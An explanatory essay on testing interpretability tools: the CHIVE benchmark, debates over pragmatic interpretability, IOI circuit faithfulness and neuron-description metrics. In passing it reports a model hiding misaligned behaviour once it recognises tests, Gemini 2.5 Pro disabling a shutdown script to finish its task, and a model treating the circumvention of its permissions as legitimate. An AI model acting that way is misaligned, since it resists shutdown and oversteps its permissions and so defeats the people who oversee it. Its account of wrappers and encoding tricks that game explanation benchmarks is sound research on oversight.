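In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Despite the parameter names, the function multiplies a random number by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When an agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. With "upper" and "lower", Gemma was still wrong 57% of the time. Removing all the surrounding code made no real difference. The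 agent concluded that the parameter names had caused the error.

Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the agent's explanations to be partly wrong, so they use the measured results of the experiments as the answer key instead. Each test item describes a behaviour and an edit, and includes the claim that the edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. False claims are hard to spot because they come from hypotheses that the agent chose to test.

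A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8 in the main test, reads the conversation and the claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true. This is the transcript-only baseline. Other predictors can also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations:

- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A *natural language autoencoder* supplies a written description of the activation at each token the predictor selects.
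- A *sparse autoencoder* supplies the 15 most active features at each selected token, with their descriptions.

The predictors are not allowed to run Gemma on the edited prompt or alter its activations. Without this rule, a copy of the whole model would again get a perfect score, because the predictor could run the experiment and report the result.

The score is how often a predictor ranks a true claim above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The researchers repeated the test with two other companies' models as predictors, on the same 1,294 claims about Gemma.

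| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini much worse. To get the tools to work, the researchers varied the number of calls and tokens, rewrote the instructions by hand, and had another model try to improve the instructions and settings overnight. They also repeated the test on a second model, Qwen3-8B, with and without visible reasoning, and on 4,433 claims about Gemma, including those they had filtered out for having vague or muddled causes. They found no improvement in any of these cases. All four researchers had worked on activation oracles and three on natural language autoencoders, so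 they had little reason to hope for this result.

The tools' output did change the predictors' answers. In one conversation, Gemma called a function with the name of a Twitch channel, "xqc", that the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt, and the predictor that saw only the transcript guessed this. But xqc is a famous streamer, and the natural language autoencoder's descriptions at that point referred to famous streamers, which led the predictor that saw them to conclude wrongly that changing the default would have no effect. In other cases the descriptions corrected a wrong guess. The autoencoder mostly made the predictor more likely to say that an edit wouldn't matter, which raised its accuracy on false claims from 74% to 81% and lowered it on true claims from 73% to 63%.

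The descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but the transcript already showed both. The predictor needed to know whether that part of the prompt caused the behaviour, and the descriptions stated this outright for only 3 of 479 true claims. Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so they carried some information, but adding them to the transcript-only predictions improved the score by just 0.001.

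A score of this kind also depends on who reads the explanation. In a separate experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to five other models, which predicted the results of edits. The weaker readers predicted better with the explanations than without them, but the stronger ones did worse, so a test using only weaker readers would have made the explanations look helpful. The explanations were confident and specific but often wrong, and the stronger readers had less to gain because they already predicted well from the transcript.

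### How much the null result settles

Karvonen and colleagues do not conclude that the tools are useless. Predicting what an edit does has no practical value, since anyone who can run the model can try the edit and see the result. People most need interpretability where they can't run such a check, for example to find out whether a model behaved well because it privately suspected it was being tested. The researchers treat CHIVE as a substitute for those cases, and a tool could fail on CHIVE but still work in them.

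The behaviours in CHIVE are also fairly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer representations inside the model, but they add that failure on simple behaviours is still not encouraging. All three tools read activations, but the causal link may be visible only in the model's weights or circuits, or it may be in the activations in a form that current tools miss. The highest possible score is also unknown, since some edits may have effects that no one could predict without trying them.

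The same kinds of tools have helped auditors find secrets that researchers had trained into a model. Such a secret stands out because it appears in the activations but not in the prompt. But in CHIVE, the cause is usually an ordinary part of the prompt.

The result matters for system cards, the documents in which AI companies report how they tested a new model. Anthropic's system cards use tools like these to describe what a model believed, for instance that it regarded getting around its permissions as legitimate. According to the post, such a statement is reassuring only if the model would have respected its permissions had it thought otherwise. That is a claim about cause and effect, although the statement sounds like a description of a mental state rather than a prediction. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims from these tools only as suggestive, and ideally testing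 them by changing the prompt or the activations.

They also note that most case studies in system cards don't report what someone could have concluded from the transcript alone, so readers can't tell how much the tool added. The same comparison is useful well beyond system cards. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined experiments in which language models had predicted labels computed from their own activations, apparently by introspection. Simple classifiers that saw only the input predicted the labels at least as well.

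People often defend interpretability tools as a source of hypotheses that researchers can then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two Claude models that were older than the publication. In every case, both models named the cause within three guesses in at least 60% of attempts, and usually in all attempts. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, this defence needs a baseline, just like any other claim about the tools.

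### Pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has reorganised its work around practical tests, a change Neel Nanda and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team gave up on near-complete reverse-engineering of networks and now starts from a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, which it calls a North Star. Since it usually can't study that goal directly, it chooses a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that should track progress towards the goal. It then tries the simplest methods first, including just reading the model's reasoning. Google DeepMind's summary of the post lists several proxy tasks, including predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour, which is very nearly what CHIVE tests.

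The team's experience with SAEs was one reason for the change. The team spent much of 2024 on them and found designs with lower reconstruction error, but could not say what a given error meant or how low it had to be. It learned more from testing specific predictions. For example, it expected classifiers built on SAE features to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary classifiers, but they mostly did not. The team cut back its SAE research as a result, though it still considers SAEs useful for discovering unexpected things inside a model.

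Its main example of success comes from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, partly because the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction in the model's activations that represented this awareness and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need a full account of how the model worked, and SAEs did no better than this simple method.

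The example also shows how a proxy can mislead. The direction might contain something related to misbehaviour as well as awareness of tests. If so, subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, and the rate would still have risen to 8%. The team considers this unlikely but says researchers need to check for it.

The team acknowledges that practical tasks are as open to Goodhart's law as any other measure. Its example is a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a test full of such admissions but miss real strategic deception.

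The blogger Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, makes a broader objection. Yogesh distinguishes what researchers learn about a model from whether a chosen number improves. A method can do well on one and badly on the other. In Yogesh's view, a field that tries to track both ends up tracking only the second, because an improved number is easier to show. Methods that look inside a model also take more resources than the methods they compete with, so the research that survives may not be the research that taught people the most. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* adds that practical tools only postpone the need for understanding. A team can train a deception detector without knowing how the model deceives, but may need that knowledge to tell whether the detector works.

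CHIVE gives some support to the idea that good predictions don't require understanding. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on thousands of edits and their effects, without requiring it to explain anything. It learned to predict how edits would change its own behaviour about as well as Opus 4.8 could. A different model trained the same way on the same data about Qwen did just as well, so the skill apparently came from learning which edits tend to matter.

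Nanda and colleagues reply that researchers should use a proxy task to check their work, never as a benchmark to optimise. They chose the word "proxy" as a reminder of this. They say researchers should keep looking for ways that success on the task could fail to reflect progress towards the goal, try the method on different data, and replace the task when it stops being informative. A proxy task can also test understanding. For example, a researcher who thinks that a model resists being shut down because its instructions conflict can predict that clearer instructions will stop it. The team tested this prediction on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a shutdown script so that it could finish its maths problems. When they told the model that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

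This answers Yogesh's objection when the prediction follows from the explanation and would have been surprising without it. The shutdown result meets the first condition but less clearly meets the second, since someone with no theory might also have tried clearer instructions. Comparing the prediction with ones made without the explanation, as in CHIVE, would show how much the explanation contributed.

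The reply is weaker as a defence against Goodhart's law. It relies on researchers noticing that a task has stopped tracking their goal, and they may have no independent way to tell. For the lie detector, they would need examples of strategic deception identified some other way.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the older programme, arguing that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it much easier to work out what is going on. Nanda's team does not want that work to stop, and says it would welcome a complicated method of this kind if it succeeded on a worthwhile task. The remaining disagreement is about how long such research should continue without passing a practical test. The team recommends checking for signs of progress after about two weeks. One critic commented that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their work would be good for. The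 team concedes this may be true of some breakthroughs and thinks part of the field should work that way, but it expects curiosity to attract enough researchers without encouragement.

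## Whether a narrow explanation can pass as a general one

Testing an explanation's predictions on altered inputs can show that it fits only the inputs its author looked at, but researchers rarely test circuits this way. They usually find a circuit on one kind of prompt and score it on more prompts of the same kind, so a high score is weak evidence about other kinds. Penalizing longer explanations doesn't solve this, since surprise accounting gave a better score to a narrower explanation of ARC's circuit whenever the test had between 2 and 53 inputs.

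### The circuit for indirect object identification

The most studied example is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for sentences that introduce Mary and John and break off just after "John gave a drink to". Researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI, because the right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object. GPT-2 small prefers the right name in 99.3% of such sentences. According to Wang and colleagues, the circuit's 26 heads carry out a simple procedure:

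1. Find all the names so far: Mary, John, John.
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that is left.

Duplicate token heads detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers copy whichever name they attend to, which is now "Mary". The circuit also has negative name movers, which make the name they attend to a less likely output, and backup name movers, which take over the copying when researchers switch off the regular ones. Switching off all the regular name movers shrank the lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 5%.

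Wang and colleagues tested the circuit with mean ablation. They took the averages from sentences with the same wording but three different names, which keeps the grammar and removes the repeated name. The circuit achieved 87% of the full model's logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as well, so this score couldn't show which was more complete. They therefore removed the same heads from both the circuit and the model and compared what remained. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads left little difference between the two, but a search for the set that produced the largest gap found one as large as 87% of the model's original logit difference.

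### How the ablation partly defines the task

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recalculated the IOI circuit's faithfulness after small changes to the test. They had compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination of choices. Several of these choices moved the score:

- Replacing activations with those from a single other sentence, instead of an average, lowered it.
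- Treating all token positions alike, instead of following the positions the circuit specifies, lowered it.
- Cutting individual connections instead of whole heads raised it. With token positions specified as well, the median was well over 100%, even though this version of the test comes closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed.
- Averaging over more sentences raised it.

The score also depends on whether we average the leads before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose "Mary" leads by 4 in the model and 3 in the circuit on one sentence, and by 0.5 in the model and 1 in the circuit on another. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which produced the lower figure on the real data too.

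The example also shows that a good average can hide poor matches on single prompts. With one fixed method, Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100% can therefore come from scores that are too high on some prompts and too low on others, much like the cancelling errors in causal scrubbing.

There is often no single correct ablation, because the choice partly defines the task. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on a tiny transformer built from a known program. At each position in a text, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which doesn't vary between inputs. Resample ablation replaces that signal with its value from another input, which changes nothing, so the connection isn't part of the circuit.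 Zero ablation sets the signal to zero, which destroys the information, so the connection is essential. In an earlier comparison, three circuit-finding algorithms scored as imperfect because they were tested with resample ablation against an answer key based on zero ablation. With a matching key, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

The choice of ablation determines what the IOI circuit explains. Under zero ablation, the circuit must work out that a name should come next as well as which name it should be. Mean ablation over sentences about people leaves in place the information that a name comes next, so it tests only how the model chooses between names. A researcher who reports the mean-ablation score as a measure of how GPT-2 completes such sentences makes a narrow explanation sound more general than it is.

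### What a faithfulness above 1 means

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit on sentences where its supposed procedure has no answer (*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*). They inserted "Mary was happy" before the part about John's gift. Both names now occur twice, so step 2 discards both. A longer version adds "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" occurs three times.

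| Sentences | Model's lead for "Mary" | Circuit's lead | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The extra mentions of "Mary" make the full model much less sure of the answer but hardly affect the circuit. Nainani and colleagues traced this difference to the ablation used to test the circuit. In the full model, the repeated "Mary" also sends a signal to the heads that detect duplicates, and one S-inhibition head divides its attention between the two names. In the circuit, only the second "John" has a path to those heads. Ablating everything else removes the competing signal, so the circuit always suppresses "John", which is always the wrong answer, and therefore favors the right name.

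When Nainani and colleagues looked for new circuits on the longer sentences, they found all the same heads, plus extra connections from the added words. The published circuit had the right heads but lacked connections that didn't matter on the original sentences.

A circuit that favours the right answer more strongly than the model does is no better as an account of the model: a score of 1.3 is as far off as 0.7. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, found more extreme cases when they looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question. On one multiple-choice question about marketing, a small Llama model gave the right option slightly less probability than the average wrong one, a difference of −0.04. On a corrupted version of the question, the difference was −0.16. A circuit scored +0.10, so it leaned towards the right answer while the model leaned away from it. Its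 normalised faithfulness was 2.15, because the formula divides by the gap of only 0.12 between the two versions. Wu and Barez propose a bounded alternative:

NDF = 1 − min(|m_M − m_C| / |m_M − m_corrupt|, 1)

Here m_corrupt is the full model's score on the corrupted question. The marketing circuit gets 0. With a baseline of 0, Nainani and colleagues' figures would give 0.71 for the sentences with "Mary" twice and 0 for those with "Mary" three times. The formula removes the reward for overshooting, but it can't reveal a problem on sentences left out of the test.

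### Circuits that miss the model's errors

A circuit can also be narrow by explaining only the model's successes on the original kind of sentence. GPT-2 small gets fewer than 1% of IOI sentences wrong, so those sentences hardly affect an average over all of them. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores successes and errors separately. Correct agreement is the share of the model's successes on which the circuit gives the same answer, and error agreement is the share of the model's errors on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer.

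GPT-2 small made errors on 884 of 100,000 test sentences. A rule that always picked the right name would therefore agree with the model on 99.1% of all sentences but on none of the errors. Most of the circuits Zhang and colleagues tested behaved similarly to this rule. They tested the published circuit and circuits from three automated methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time if doing so barely changes the output, EAP-IG estimates the importance of each connection from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. With mean ablation, the results were as follows:

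| Circuit | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Each circuit has only two names to choose from, so choosing at random would reproduce half of the model's errors. All four circuits reproduced fewer. The three automated methods were set up to match the model's whole output distribution, without favoring correct answers, but their circuits still failed to reproduce most of the errors. The EAP-IG circuit did best, with 6,498 connections, about a fifth of those in the model. With resample ablation, the published circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but its agreement with the model on correct answers fell to 91.2% and its faithfulness to 0.644. A researcher who relied on faithfulness would therefore have preferred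 the version of the test that hid the circuit's failure to reproduce errors.

The rarity of errors is only part of the cause. On a set of difficult science questions, a Gemma model was wrong on 38.4% of the examples used to find the circuit. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections matched 80.3% of the model's successes but only 54.4% of its errors. In a follow-up on IOI, Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the weight in ACDC's search. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on successes fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. At the error rate in the main test, that would mean about 245 more matching errors and 7,600 fewer matching successes per 100,000 sentences.

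The problem doesn't affect every circuit. In a task where a small model completes the documentation of a Python function, an EAP-IG circuit matched 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of successes. But the gap can also shrink because a circuit matches fewer successes. For the hand-found circuit on the same task, switching from mean to resample ablation narrowed the gap from 41 to 8 percentage points, mostly because the share of successes it matched fell from 77.1% to 47.2%.

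Errors may also be harder to reproduce because the model's top two answers tend to be close, so a small disturbance can change the answer. To check this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a success in which the top two answers were about equally close. This removed some of the gaps between successes and errors. A circuit for Llama on the difficult science questions matched 80.0% of all successes and 54.9% of errors, but only 46.7% of the close successes. On IOI, the gap remained in every configuration. The published circuit with mean ablation matched 94.9% of the close successes and 14.8% of the errors paired with them.

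### Restoring the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues then searched for attention heads that would recover the errors when added to the published circuit. They selected 63 additions, each a head at a particular position in the sentence, and tested the result on 26,000 new sentences containing 225 errors. Error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while correct agreement fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. The larger circuit matched 137 more errors but 106 fewer correct answers, so overall agreement rose by only 0.12 percentage points. Random additions with the same structure reached 17% to 41% error agreement.

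The additions revealed that the object being given affects which name the model suppresses, an effect the three-step procedure leaves out. In "Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model wrongly answers "Courtney". Zhang and colleagues kept each sentence but replaced the information that the added heads took from the object word with information from a sentence about a snack. The larger circuit then switched to the right name in 107 of the 137 recovered cases. When they held the output of the S-inhibition heads fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The researchers don't know which property of the object matters.

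Error agreement can be gamed too. Every IOI error is a choice of the repeated name, so adding a constant to that name's logit will reproduce more errors without explaining any of them. A circuit that always chose the repeated name would score 100% on errors and 0% on successes. Zhang and colleagues also tried ablating with activations from sentences that the model gets wrong. This raised error agreement, but a constant logit shift raised it at least as much while losing about as many successes. The 63 additions did better than a constant shift, which reproduced only 20.4% of errors at the same agreement on successes.

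In tasks with more possible answers, the circuit has to reproduce the model's particular wrong answer, but adding a constant to its answer scores can still raise error agreement. For a Qwen model on the science questions, adding a fitted constant for each answer letter raised error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8% and correct agreement from 59.3% to 70.3%, although the circuit was no better an explanation. Error agreement is therefore convincing only alongside correct agreement and a comparison with a simple shift of this kind. Zhang and colleagues call error agreement a necessary test but not a sufficient one.

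### Testing a circuit on other versions of its task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested how well circuits transfer to other versions of the same task. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, changing the wording, the number of items or the kind of name. The IOI versions included sentences with three people and sentences about "Person X" and "Person Y". They found a circuit for each version and tested it on related versions in up to three models. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it scored lower on a related version than the circuit found on that version, by more than sampling noise could explain.

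| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Finding which object is in a box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some failures were large. In one version of the box task, the prompt lists eight objects and then asks about one of them. A Qwen model's circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

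The count of circuits that transferred may be too high, because a circuit fails only if its score is too low. The published IOI circuit would pass by this rule on sentences that mention "Mary" three times, where it scored 2.586. Some of the circuits counted may therefore have exceeded the model's performance.

A circuit that is faithful on varied prompts may combine several narrow mechanisms rather than contain one general mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with box questions in equal numbers and found a single circuit for both in a Llama model. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as the circuits found for each task separately. The addition-only circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box-only circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Nearly all the mixed circuit's connections came from one or both of the separate circuits, so it was largely two narrow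 explanations joined together.

Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which connections matter for each, then finding a circuit for every group. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, this grouping mostly separated the two versions. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

### When different circuits share a mechanism

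Two circuits with different connections can work the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task. A model sees five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the same five again, and must repeat the target. They varied only how common the words were in the training data. They obtained 75 circuits from three runs for each combination of five models and five sets of words.

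The circuits for rare and common words contained different connections but worked about equally well on each other's words. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most of the word sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on words of the same frequency also gave different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable sets of connections, and that small differences in the data can change which set it picks.

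The check on whether the tests could detect a real difference used small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or answering from memory. The tests detected the difference in the six models that used different components for the two rules. The main result is still limited because the tests could miss advantages smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy, and they didn't measure differences between token positions or between features within a component.

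This result is compatible with Rai and colleagues' findings. Continuing a repeated sequence is nearly the same task as copying, and it is the only task on which all their circuits transferred. The failures to transfer came from changes to the prompt's structure, which Bayat Makou and colleagues kept fixed. Both studies suggest that researchers should judge whether mechanisms differ by running each circuit on the other's inputs, which is much more informative than comparing lists of connections. On a scale where 1 means identical, the median overlap in Rai and colleagues' study was 0.54 when both circuits transferred and still 0.45 when neither did.

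Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a common shortcut makes circuits look better than they are. Many tests keep all outgoing connections of each component in the circuit, including those the search removed. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections. These inflated scores might still rank circuits correctly, but they don't show that the selected connections are enough. Miller and colleagues had found a difference in the opposite direction on the IOI circuit, so researchers can't correct for the choice with a fixed adjustment.

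### Descriptions based on a single dataset

Written descriptions of neurons and features can be narrow for the same reason. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, its top examples began with a date and described a historical event. Among sentences from novels, they included ones about characters taking out a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie.

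Someone who had seen only Quora questions could have written a clear description of a neuron and confirmed it on new Quora questions. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four datasets.

Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both annotators saw a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets that most activated a neuron, and in only 4 of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. But they also both saw a pattern in 27 of 33 sets chosen using a random direction in the space of activations. A clear pattern in the sentences that most activate a neuron is therefore no evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit.

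Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space. The sentences farthest along any direction within one dataset therefore tend to be close together and about the same thing. In another dataset, the farthest sentences come from a different part of the space. Some directions do track the same words in several datasets, but researchers can identify them only by testing more than one dataset.

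### Whether a metric notices the wrong breadth

Even on a good dataset, a metric may fail to notice that a description is too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with a neuron that is active on pets. The test has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the dogs and the cat. Two standard measures are

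recall = active pictures that fit the description / all active pictures

precision = active pictures that fit the description / all pictures that fit it

For "dog", two of the three active pictures fit the description, so recall is 2/3. Both pictures that fit are active, so precision is 1. For "animal", all three active pictures fit, so recall is 1, but only three of the six pictures that fit are active, so precision is 1/2. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that are active and fit the description, divided by the number that are active, fit it, or both.

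| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If a neuron responds to pets, the descriptions "pet" and "animal" score equally well on recall, and "pet", "dog" and "cat" score equally well on precision. Many evaluations measure only one of the two. In some, people see the pictures that most activate a neuron and judge whether the description fits. This measures recall, so it favours descriptions that are too broad. Others generate new pictures from the description and check whether the neuron responds, which favours descriptions that are too specific.

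Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests for metrics. Both start with labels that mark which inputs fit the correct description of a neuron. The missing labels test deletes about half of the positive labels at random, as if the description were too narrow. The extra labels test adds random positive labels until there are about twice as many, as if it were too broad. A good metric should give a lower score in both cases. The table shows how often the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over experiments on vision and language models.

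| Metric | Labels missing | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, half the inputs chosen for high activity | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Only five of the 18 metrics passed both tests, including a version on idealised neurons: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 (which combines precision and recall) and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). Balanced accuracy, which stops a judge from scoring well by labelling everything active, failed because many neurons are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 100,000 passages, and a description fits those 100 plus 100 others. Precision is only 50%, but balanced accuracy is ½(100/100 + 99,800/99,900), or 99.95%. A test using only 20 randomly chosen inactive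 passages would have about a 98% chance of including none of the 100 that the description wrongly fits.

Sampling matters just as much for correlation. OpenAI's simulation scoring and some later work on SAE features mixed strongly activating passages with random ones. Correlation passes both tests on a uniform sample, but on this mixture its score often doesn't fall when extra labels are added, because the many strongly activating inputs make it behave more like recall.

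The errors in real descriptions aren't labels added at random, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tried replacing concepts with broader categories that contain them. They got nearly the same results. They treat passing these tests as a minimum requirement for a metric. Passing can't make up for a narrow dataset. If the pet example didn't include the picture of the cat, "dog" would have perfect recall, precision and IoU.

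## Whether a metric survives being optimised

The metric tests described so far mostly used flaws that nobody had chosen, such as labels deleted at random. In practice, researchers keep whichever method scores best, and some now train models to write explanations that maximise the score. As a result, the explanations people read are no longer typical of those used to test the metric.

Suppose one candidate explanation in 1,000 gets a top score because of a quirk in the metric. A sample of 81 descriptions, the number Paulo and colleagues had people rate, would have a 92% chance of containing none. A search through 10,000 candidates would find about ten and rank them above explanations that don't exploit the quirk. Training can also produce explanations that exploit a quirk even if no early candidate did, because every small step towards exploiting it raises the score.

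### Better scores for the same highlighted words

Two standard scores for highlighted words compare the model's confidence on a full text x with its confidence on parts of it. Let e be the highlighted words, x∖e the text without them, and f the model's confidence in the label it predicts for the full text.

sufficiency = f(e) − f(x)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x∖e)

Suppose a model is 95% confident that a film review is positive, 90% confident when given only the highlighted words, and 70% confident when given only the rest. Sufficiency is then −0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.25. Higher is better for both, and their sum can't exceed 1.

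Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law Applies to NLP’s Explanation Benchmarks*, raised both scores without improving any explanation. Neither the highlighted words alone nor a review with those words removed looks like an ordinary review, so they trained a detector to tell the three kinds of input apart and built it into a wrapper around the model. The wrapper passes ordinary reviews to the original model, so the predictions and highlights stay the same. It returns 100% confidence in the label when it detects highlighted words alone, and 0% when it detects a review with those words removed.

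On film reviews, with 10% of the words highlighted, the scores changed as follows:

| How the words were chosen | Comprehensiveness | With wrapper | Sum of both scores | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| At random | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

Random highlights scored higher with the wrapper than any real method did without it. Most of the gain came from comprehensiveness. The original model was still 78% confident on average without the highlighted words, so that figure had a lot of room to fall. Sufficiency had less room to improve because the model was already 86% confident on the highlighted words alone.

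This trick requires control of the model, so it isn't a concern when researchers explain someone else's model. It matters when one party supplies both the model and the highlights, for example to an auditor. Hsia and colleagues also reject the objection that this is merely cheating. In their view, a benchmark is useful only if trying hard to raise the score within the rules leads to better technology.

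One defence is to retrain the model on texts with words removed, so that such texts are no longer unfamiliar to it. But the score then applies to the retrained model rather than the one people wanted to explain.

### When the choice of words carries the answer

Some systems select a few words from a text as the explanation, then classify the text from those words alone. If the selector and classifier are trained together, they can develop a code, such as selecting a full stop for a positive review and a comma for a negative one. The classifier can then always recover the label, but the punctuation mark doesn't show what made the review positive or negative.

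EVAL-X, a test from 2021, is meant to detect such codes. It passes the selected words to a separate evaluator trained to classify randomly masked texts. The evaluator wasn't trained on the code, so its accuracy should drop sharply if the selected words contain one.

Hsia and colleagues got around this with a code based on word counts. They took the model's predicted label and selected the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. Apart from the predicted label, this uses no information about the model. The model was right on 92.5% of full reviews. The evaluator was right 61.5% of the time when given one selected word, 83.7% with ten and 92.4% with 100. They counted a drop of more than 10% as detection, so the code went undetected with ten or more words. Someone with access to the evaluator can avoid detection with a single word, by trying words until one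 produces the desired label.

Words typical of positive reviews are some reason to call a review positive, so the evaluator isn't entirely wrong to accept them. But they aren't evidence of how the model reached its answer.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, worked out what such codes have in common. In one of their examples, a method explains which facts about a patient point to pneumonia rather than a cold. It reads the whole medical record, then shows the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and hair colour if it isn't. Suppose half the patients have pneumonia and the full record gives the right answer for 90% of each group. For a patient who is 170 cm tall:

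P(pneumonia | height is 170 cm) = 0.5

P(pneumonia | height is 170 cm, and the method chose to show height) = 0.9

The height itself is useless, and all the information lies in which fact the method selected. The formal definition generalises this. Let v be the set of inputs that the method selects, a their values, and E_v an indicator that equals 1 when the method selects exactly v. An explanation is encoding if, with more than zero probability, it takes a form in which the label y still depends on E_v after the reader knows the selected values:

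q(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ q(y | x_v = a)

Here q is the probability in the data. If the two sides are equal, a reader who ignores the choice and looks only at the values loses no information.

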